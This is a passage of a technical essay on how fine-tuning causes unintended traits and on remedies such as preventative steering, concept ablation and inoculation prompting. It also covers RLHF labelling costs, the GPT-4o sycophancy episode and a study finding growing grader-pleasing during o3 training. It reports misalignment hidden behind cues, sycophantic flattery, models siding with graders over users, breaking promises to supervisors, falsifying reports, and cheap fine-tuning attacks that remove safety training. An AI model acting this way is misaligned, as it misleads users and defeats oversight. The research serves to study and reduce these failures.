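Subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank training, which learns a small add-on to the weights, and not when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent failed to produce it because a few very large gradients outweighed the consistent signal. *Beyond Owls* (2026), which studied the transfer of skills, found an effect that a vector didn't reproduce. On a counting task with numbers larger than any in the teacher's training, a student reached 11.1% accuracy, while a vector optimized for the task reached 0.0%.

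Inspecting every training example may not be enough for a developer, because a filter for flattery would pass a list of numbers written by a flattering copy of the same model.

### Supplying or removing a variable during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed a remedy called preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data are most probable when the trait is at level 3 and the model starts at 0. If steering supplies 3, training creates no pressure to learn the trait, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering supplies only 1, training adds the missing 2. If it supplies 5, training lowers the model's own level to −2 to compensate.

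Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), takes the variable away instead. For an unwanted direction u of length 1, it replaces each activation during training by

h ← h − (h·u)u

Changes along the direction u then have no effect on the output, so they can't reduce the loss, and training has to fit the data another way. The directions can be sparse autoencoder features that a person has read and judged irrelevant to the task. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models and balanced safety and task performance better than early stopping did.

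Nadaf similarly projected out his persona subspace, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach. The broad trait and the narrow behaviour apparently relied on the same directions in that model, so no choice of projection strength would fully separate them.

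### Describing the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting is meant to have a similar effect using text alone. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the prompt out when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in all capitals.

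Like truth and confidence in the two-variable model's single example, the two traits always occurred together, so the data didn't separate them. But the instruction to speak Spanish already made a Spanish response probable, so the Spanish added little to the loss and created little pressure to make Spanish more probable in general. The loss still doesn't determine what the model does without the prompt. That depends on how the trained behaviour generalizes, and in this case it generalized the way the researchers wanted.

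To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It sharply reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. Inoculation also had side effects. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capitals. The researchers couldn't explain why, and the same thing didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model.

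### How the remedies compare

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B with four harmful data sets (code, law, medicine and security). They counted it in a defence's favour if the model still learned the narrow bad behaviour, because that behaviour stands in for whatever a developer wants to teach, and a defence that blocks it has blocked too much. The table gives averages over the four data sets, in percent. Each score comes from a single run.

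| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Harmful data, no defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| With preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| With an inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| With 5% selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

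Preventative steering almost eliminated the broad effect, but it often weakened the narrow one too. On legal advice, bad answers in the trained field fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Inoculation preserved the narrow effect but reduced the broad one much less, although it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model. Mixing in ordinary conversations gave the best balance between suppressing the broad effect and keeping the narrow one. The researchers chose examples to which models already misaligned by other data assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. Better data made fine-tuning more selective, as it did with the traces on unrelated text.

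The KL penalty also prevented the model from learning algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, presumably because the right answers were so improbable for the original model. Preventative steering interfered with reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% when an evil vector was added during training and fell to 38% with a stronger vector. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so a vector that makes those answers worse probably leaves it with little to learn from. Inoculation prompting didn't have this problem.

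In a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventative steering to sycophancy and hallucination in three models and found side effects on traits that nobody had meant to change. Fine-tuning raised the two target traits to between 89% and 100%, and even the strongest steering left hallucination at 70% or more. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell by 39 to 85 points, so the hallucination vector had affected refusals more than hallucination.

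That side effect was welcome, and it may have partly undone damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models much more compliant. For sycophancy, the changes were small and their direction varied between safety tests. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Each result comes from one run, but the differences for hallucination are too large and consistent to dismiss as noise.

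### Misalignment that waits for a cue

A remedy can also make misaligned answers rare on the usual test questions but leave them more common under other prompts. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 harmless conversations, then asked the test questions with a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string. The rate of misaligned answers was only 0.41%, but about ten times the rate without that system prompt.

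Diluting the bad data left much more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to no more than 2.1% of the ordinary questions, but to 31.2% with the coding cue. Training on the mixture had apparently made the model's misbehavior depend on the cue. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test their mixtures with such cues, so their best result may look better than it is.

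Inoculated models also respond to cues. Dubiński and colleagues used a data set that had made GPT-4.1 give its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in a distinctive format. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", models from most runs almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the behaviour back in some runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts revive suppressed behaviour most strongly when their activations are closest to those of the inoculation context. Resemblance to the training prompt seems to matter more than the new prompt's instructions.

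Researchers have reduced this problem but not solved it. In a different experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, training GPT-4.1 on its own responses instead of another model's cut the rate under a restored inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a variant with an invented token, but every related cue still raised misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in a model's statements about itself worked better than inoculation on one data set, and that combining the two reduced the effect of similar prompts.

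### What a developer has to know in advance

Most of these remedies require someone to name the unwanted variable before training starts. Tan and colleagues tested this with a placebo prompt, which said that the model writes code but didn't mention errors in the code. It gave no protection, while a similar prompt that mentioned subtle errors did. Prompts that mentioned malice also worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil. The description can be fairly loose, though. Mentioning "an unusual token" was enough to protect a model against a hidden trigger, so the developer had to suspect that there was a trigger but didn't have to identify it.

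Persona vectors likewise begin with a description of a trait. Concept ablation can start from features nobody thought of beforehand, but someone has to train a sparse autoencoder for the model and recognize which features don't belong. Early stopping and added data don't require naming the variable, but they do require a test that reveals it, and the experiments with cues show that a test can easily miss it. To detect an owl preference hidden in numbers, a developer would first have to think of asking about owls.

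Wang and colleagues came closest to finding the variable without knowing the behaviour. They ranked features by how much their activation increased on the fine-tuning data, without using the test questions, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which the usual test detected no misalignment. But the researchers already knew which features to look for in that list, and they didn't show that someone without this knowledge could pick out the ones that would cause harm.

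## The cost of human supervision in RLHF

Most remedies for side effects require a developer to name the unwanted trait in advance. In RLHF, the people who compare responses can object to a trait the developer never thought of. Critics say these comparisons cost developers too much. Whether they do depends on the price of a comparison and how much it reveals about the property the developer wants to change.

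### The first detailed record of labelling

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human choices. Labellers from Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four responses. Offering four at once saved time because a labeller had to read the text only once. In an earlier version of the task, labellers rated responses from 1 to 10, but good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

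Two of the tasks were about style. The model continued a passage of fiction by 24 tokens, and labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. For each task, evaluators compared a model trained on 5,000 labels with the untuned model. They preferred the trained model's text in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 labels worked about equally well.

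The researchers also tried doing without human labels on the happiness task by rewarding the model with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Evaluators preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. Satisfaction with a product is related to happiness in a story, but not closely enough for the classifier to replace people.

A few thousand labels were enough because the reward model generalized from them. In each run, it scored all 2 million responses the language model produced, or 400 for each of the 5,000 labels. Any mistake in the reward model affected training on the same scale.

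The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 labels each. The model mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to reference summaries written by people in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries in 55% and 60% of cases, respectively.

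Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each data set and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 for each from the untuned model. Their instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so copying was an easy way to score well. That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was quick, in which case the model learned their shortcut along with the task.

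### How much a label tells the reward model

To measure the quality of the labels, the researchers compared how often two people picked the same response out of four:

| Who chose | Happiness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| An author of the paper and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much information the labels contained. A choice among four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and errors reduce that. Suppose that each question has one right answer, that any of the four is equally likely to be right, and that each labeller finds it with the same probability p. Suppose also that labellers err independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong answers. Two labellers then agree either by both being right or by making the same mistake:

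p² + (1 − p)²/3 = 0.38

The solution is p ≈ 0.56, so a labeller is right about 56% of the time. The information in one label is

I = 2 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/3] ≈ 0.32 bits

and 5,000 labels contain about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. The margin of error on the 38% alone puts the total anywhere between about 1,400 and 1,800 bits. Other assumptions matter too. About one label in six repeated a question that somebody else had already answered, and repeats add less than new questions do. On the other hand, two equally good responses lower agreement without anyone making a mistake, so labellers may have been more reliable than 56% suggests. By the same formula, a label from one of the authors was worth 0.88 bits, nearly three times as much.

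For happiness, the assumptions predict that an author and a labeller should agree 47% of the time, which is close to the measured 44%. For summaries, they predict 52%, but the measured figure was only 38%. Labellers agreed with one another more often than with the authors, which suggests that they shared a criterion the authors didn't use, possibly a preference for copied text. More labels can average out independent mistakes, but they make a shared preference easier for the reward model to learn. The inference that labellers shared a criterion relies on the breakdown in the paper's appendix, because the main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers.

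The sparse autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. Naming one of them takes 21 bits, so even 1,600 bits could in principle pick out 76 features to change. But a preference label records only which of four texts somebody liked best, which doesn't identify the feature to change. For steering a specific variable, the labels' lack of relevant information is a bigger problem than the small amount of information they contain overall.

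### Costs that the label count leaves out

Ziegler and colleagues report only the labels they used, leaving out those Scale collected for quality control. Scale first had a small group of trusted labellers answer a large number of questions, and kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these into the freelancers' work as tests and dropped people who did badly. For a short training run, this quality control could easily take more labels than the training itself, although a company can spread the cost over several tasks by keeping the good workers.

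The researchers also collected labels throughout training, because a reward model trained only on the untuned model's text may misjudge the different text that the model writes later. They retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries, evaluators preferred the result to that of a run with the same number of labels collected in advance in 64% of cases on Reddit and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) For the style tasks, collecting labels during training made no difference. It also meant that an error in one part of the system stopped everything, and that poor labelling was often discovered only after the reward model had been trained on it. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches, with a pause in training between them.

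One programming error showed how a single score can combine separate judgments, in this case about happiness and sexual content. The instructions for the happiness task told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. The error reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time, and the labellers had no way to stop the run.

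If the reward had measured happiness alone, reversing it should have produced sad stories. The labellers had followed their instructions, but the reward model had to combine their judgments of happiness and explicitness into one number, and explicitness had the larger effect on the lowest scores.

### How long safety training lasts

Later training can undo the behavior that human labels were collected to produce. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chat models that had already gone through extensive safety training, including RLHF. The fine-tuning data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers.

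To test safety, the researchers built a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score before and after one pass through the training data. The starting rates differ because the researchers used each data set's own system prompt, both before and after training.

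| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training Llama-2 on questions about images raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 18.8%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data didn't necessarily. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weaker, perhaps because the original safety data had covered them less well.

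Adding safety examples to the new training data restored only part of the lost safety. With 250 examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate. The researchers point out that the original training had used RLHF, while their repair used only example responses. A company that fine-tunes a chat model for its own customers may therefore have to pay for safety training again, and may not restore all of the original safety.

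Qi and colleagues also attacked the models deliberately. These attacks removed far more of the safety training for less than a dollar, although the developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for that training. Because of this contrast, the paper suggests that RLHF and safety fine-tuning make only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Neither this study nor the one on GPT-2 measured a latent variable. The harmfulness scores measure answers, so they can't show whether fine-tuning removed a variable for refusal or bypassed it. The idea of surface-level changes fits the DPO experiment on GPT-2 medium, which left the toxic vectors in place. But that experiment used a different model and different training, and only comparing activations could show whether the same thing happened in Llama-2.

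### From thousands of labels to an industry

After 2019, developers collected many more labels. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, on about 33,000 prompts. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives at least 200,000 pairwise comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 the following year. Fortune (2024) recounts that critics attacked OpenAI for using outsourced workers in Kenya, who earned less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

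Ordinary comparisons still cost little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training a family of reward models, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-labelled pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label. Fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

Specialists charge far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that in October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train models, experts in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks rates advertised on job boards, listed a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median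 ranged from $24 to $300 depending on the platform. Advertised rates can differ from what people actually earn, and platforms may use the same label for rather different work.

Suppose that a developer needs as many comparisons as one of the style tasks did in 2019, and that a specialist takes five minutes over each:

| Who compares the responses | Cost per comparison | Cost of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
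| Trained labellers, at Skywork's prices | $0.10–$0.70 | $500–$3,500 |
| A mathematician or scientist at $90 an hour | $7.50 | $37,500 |
| A lawyer at $400 an hour | $33 | $167,000 |

The cost of human supervision depends on what people have to judge. Most readers can tell whether a reply opens with a compliment, so a developer who wants less flattery could buy thousands of labels cheaply. Judging whether a legal argument is sound is harder and requires a qualified person, so those labels cost more. Changing activations directly wouldn't remove that cost if the developer still needed experts to identify the sound arguments.

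The industry's totals are much larger. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor, the company he runs, has more than five million experts in its network. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models, according to financial documents seen by Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, according to a Chinese account of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That would be about $410 million for the half-year.

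Estimates for the whole market are less certain. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, the head of the labelling company Labelbox, who sells training data, estimates that each leading Western laboratory spends over $1 billion a year on it. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates the total for all outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang divided the combined 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies by the cost of computation for the final training runs of leading models released that year, and got about 3.1. But the revenues include all the labelling companies' work, while the computing costs leave out failed runs, experiments and data centre construction. Human data could therefore cost more than computation in this comparison and still be a modest part of a laboratory's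 budget.

Zhu and Kang also give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Its training took $360 of computation and 600 annotated examples, which they value at $60,000, assuming $100 each. Even at $10 each, the examples would have cost about 17 times as much as the computation. The cost of labels may therefore matter most for small, specialized projects, since they spend so little on computation.

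These totals cover more than RLHF. Data spending now includes paying experts to write example solutions, devise tasks with checkable answers, and build tests and practice environments for AI agents. Preference comparisons are one part of that spending, and there is no published figure for their share. The claim that human supervision costs too much is strongest for expert judgments and weak for judgments of tone, which critics of RLHF most often use as examples.

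### AI judges in place of people

Developers can avoid much of the cost by having a language model make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, these comparisons are based on a list of written principles. First, the model being trained criticizes and revises its own responses according to the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. Then the model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI judge chooses the one that fits the principles better. Developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method reduced the need for human labels on harmlessness in particular.

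This approach is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google estimated in 2023 that an AI comparison cost less than a tenth as much as a human one, and the gap has probably grown since then. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares the costs of labelling hateful comments on TikTok. People labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Classifying a short comment is easier than comparing two long responses, so these prices don't apply directly to RLHF, but the difference is nearly 80 times, so AI feedback could still be much cheaper there even if the gap is smaller.

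AI labels are cheap and can also be good. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that, on summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between models trained with human feedback and models trained with AI feedback. The survey also mentions later work in which AI feedback made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct. That work proposed mixing human and AI labels to address the problem.

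The survey describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as having little noise but more bias. Extra labels can reduce errors caused by noise, but not those caused by a consistent bias. Suppose each person picks the better of two responses 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote of five people is then right 84% of the time. If an AI judge always picks the longer response, asking it five times gives the same answer each time, and that answer is wrong whenever the longer response is worse.

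People can share biases too, as the labels for Reddit summaries suggest, so the difference between them and AI judges is one of degree. An AI judge's biases may be easier to study, because developers can run it on thousands of test pairs that differ only in length or tone and see which version it prefers. Doing this with people would be slow and expensive.

More labels of the same kind may also add very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set hardly improved its reward models. They improved when people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and an automatic process selected and corrected tens of millions more. The paper attributes most of the gain to the human work, which covered only a couple of percent of the final data.

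AI feedback doesn't by itself make the training signal more specific. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a 2026 statistical survey, not Lambert's book of the same name) describes it as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI judge does. The reward model still learns from a choice between two texts, without a reason attached. A written principle such as "choose the response that flatters less" could narrow the judge's question, but a developer could ask people the same question.

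### Asking narrower questions

Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that labellers disagree when asked only to pick the best summary. A labeller might have to choose between an inaccurate summary, a repetitive one and one that leaves out the main point. Careful people weigh those faults differently, and even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 61% of choices. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people might accept each other's criticisms without agreeing on which fault matters most.

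Later projects split the judgment into parts. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when it made Llama 2. For Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 dialogue system, labellers judged whether a response broke one particular rule, a method *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls targeted human judgments and rule-level decomposition. Other researchers asked people to mark factual errors, irrelevant passages and missing information separately, and trained a reward model for each.

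Split labels remove the doubt about why somebody preferred a response, but they don't remove correlations between the responses themselves. Consider three questions about two kinds of pair:

| First response | Second response | Which is better? | Which flatters less? | Which is shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and frank | Long and flattering | First | First | First |
| Long and frank | Short and flattering | Depends on the labeller | First | Second |

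If the data contain only pairs like those in the top row, all three questions get the same answers. A reward model trained on "Which flatters less?" could then learn to reward short responses, even though every labeller understood the question and answered it correctly. The developer needs both the narrow question and pairs like those in the bottom row, where the less flattering response is not the shorter one, much as the two-variable model needed an example of a hesitant user with a true claim.

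Choosing pairs carefully can therefore help more than collecting a larger number of them. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested ways to choose which responses people should compare when the budget is small. Their best method borrows from Swiss-style chess tournaments, which match players with similar scores, and picks pairs by estimating how much each comparison will reveal. It clearly outperformed choosing pairs at random. The method is meant to improve the overall ranking of responses, but a developer could use the same idea to look for pairs that differ in flattery and match in length and warmth.

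Rubrics take this division of work further. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by an expert for a particular question, and an AI judge checks a response against each one. A lawyer, for example, can write the criteria once and the judge can apply them to any number of responses, which makes efficient use of the lawyer's expensive time. For some criteria, a program can replace the judge. It can check whether a mathematical answer is right, as in the training of Tülu 3, or whether code passes its tests. Such checks cost almost nothing to repeat, but they work only for properties that a program can recognize, which don't include warmth.

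Most training methods add the results into one reward before they update the model. Suppose that a rubric gives 2 points for accuracy, 1 for avoiding flattery and 1 for warmth:

R = 2 × accurate + 1 × unflattering + 1 × warm

An accurate reply that is warm but flattering gets 3 points, and so does an accurate reply that is cold but unflattering, so training favours neither. If the developer doubles the points for avoiding flattery, the cold reply gets 4 and the flattering one still gets 3, so training reduces both flattery and warmth.

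An accurate, unflattering and warm reply would get 5 points under the new weights, and training would favour it over both. But reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the model writes. If the model seldom writes such replies, training can seldom reward them, however exact the rubric's criteria are. The developer could make them more common by asking for them in a prompt during training, or by starting with supervised fine-tuning on examples.

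A rubric still scores only text, but it lets a developer track each criterion separately during training. If the warmth score falls as flattery declines, the developer can stop training and reweight the criteria. A single preference score could keep rising even as warmth fell.

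## Evidence from deployed models: flattery, pleasing the grader and awareness of tests

Commercial developers usually train a model on several scores at once, and changing how the scores are combined can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI believes this happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

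### Flattery in GPT-4o

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After the April update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains such updates with SFT on a broad set of good responses, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

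OpenAI thinks that the combined changes in the GPT-4o update weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Changing the weights of the reward signals could reverse which reply training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering reply 1.5 points more. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the frank reply leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. This can happen even when the feedback accurately records what users liked. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

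Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks of human evaluators instead of improving their responses. The copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summaries were an earlier example.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model liked it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the update had added to the reward, so it was a poor check on whether the signal was misleading. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

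OpenAI first introduced a new system prompt, late on the Sunday after the release. It said this was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt was faster, but OpenAI gives no figures for its effect. Restoring the old weights was unselective because it undid the whole update, including changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data.

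Neither remedy involved retraining. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described plans to refine both training and system prompts, but the two statements contain no measurements of a retrained model. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether further training could have reduced flattery without affecting anything else.

The earlier version was more balanced, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but the timing isn't enough to identify which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To isolate the effect of the feedback signal, OpenAI could train two copies of the same model that differ only in whether the reward includes it. Outsiders could observe the flattery, but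 they depend on OpenAI's account for its cause, and that account doesn't include how often the model flattered people before or after the update.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model can also learn to please the grader, the automated process that scores it. This is hard to notice when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that follows the grader then behaves identically to one that follows the developer.

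In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed about both. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. If each copy then wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

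The researchers could have put the preferences in a prompt, but models often treat claims in a prompt as doubtful. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code in the users' style. The researchers used fine-tuning instead so that the model would treat the false preference as something it had already learned. They trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what people or graders preferred but not how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

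The styles were deliberately unimportant, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of answers that use a given style, the preference for the grader over users is

gap = logit R(grader wants the style, users don't) − logit R(users want the style, grader doesn't)

where logit(R) = log [R/(1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm makes it possible to compare a common style with a rare one, whose rate has less room to fall.

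An earlier version of the experiment shows that fine-tuning can affect more than the intended belief. That version changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time, but the model then attributed the new preference to other parties too. For instance, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must want the same style, and adopted it. Giving two parties conflicting preferences solved the problem for the measurement but didn't make the fine-tuning more selective.

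The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and training moved it towards users without fully reversing this. The method may therefore be better at detecting a change in a model than at finding its overriding aim.

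### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies to cover every combination of style and pair of parties, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

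Averaged over all the tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, leadership and European law grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better, those preferences should have strengthened too. The growth was clearest on short programming tasks and on a task that tempts the model to break a promise. It was smaller and less certain on ordinary agentic coding and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

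The researchers then used the promise task to test honesty. To complete the task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then use it anyway. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, with the gap calculated from the rounded rates.

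| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. The large change came when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promise nearly every time. Its honesty in this test depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

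In the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents made the model break promises much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, regardless of which party was supposed to value it. This is another side effect of fine-tuning, and subtracting one copy's result from the other's removes it only if it affected both copies equally.

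These results show that reward-seeking increased during one training run, but not which tasks or rewards increased it. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran the same kind of test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind used for Tülu 3. The null result suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 finding because it comes from a different model.

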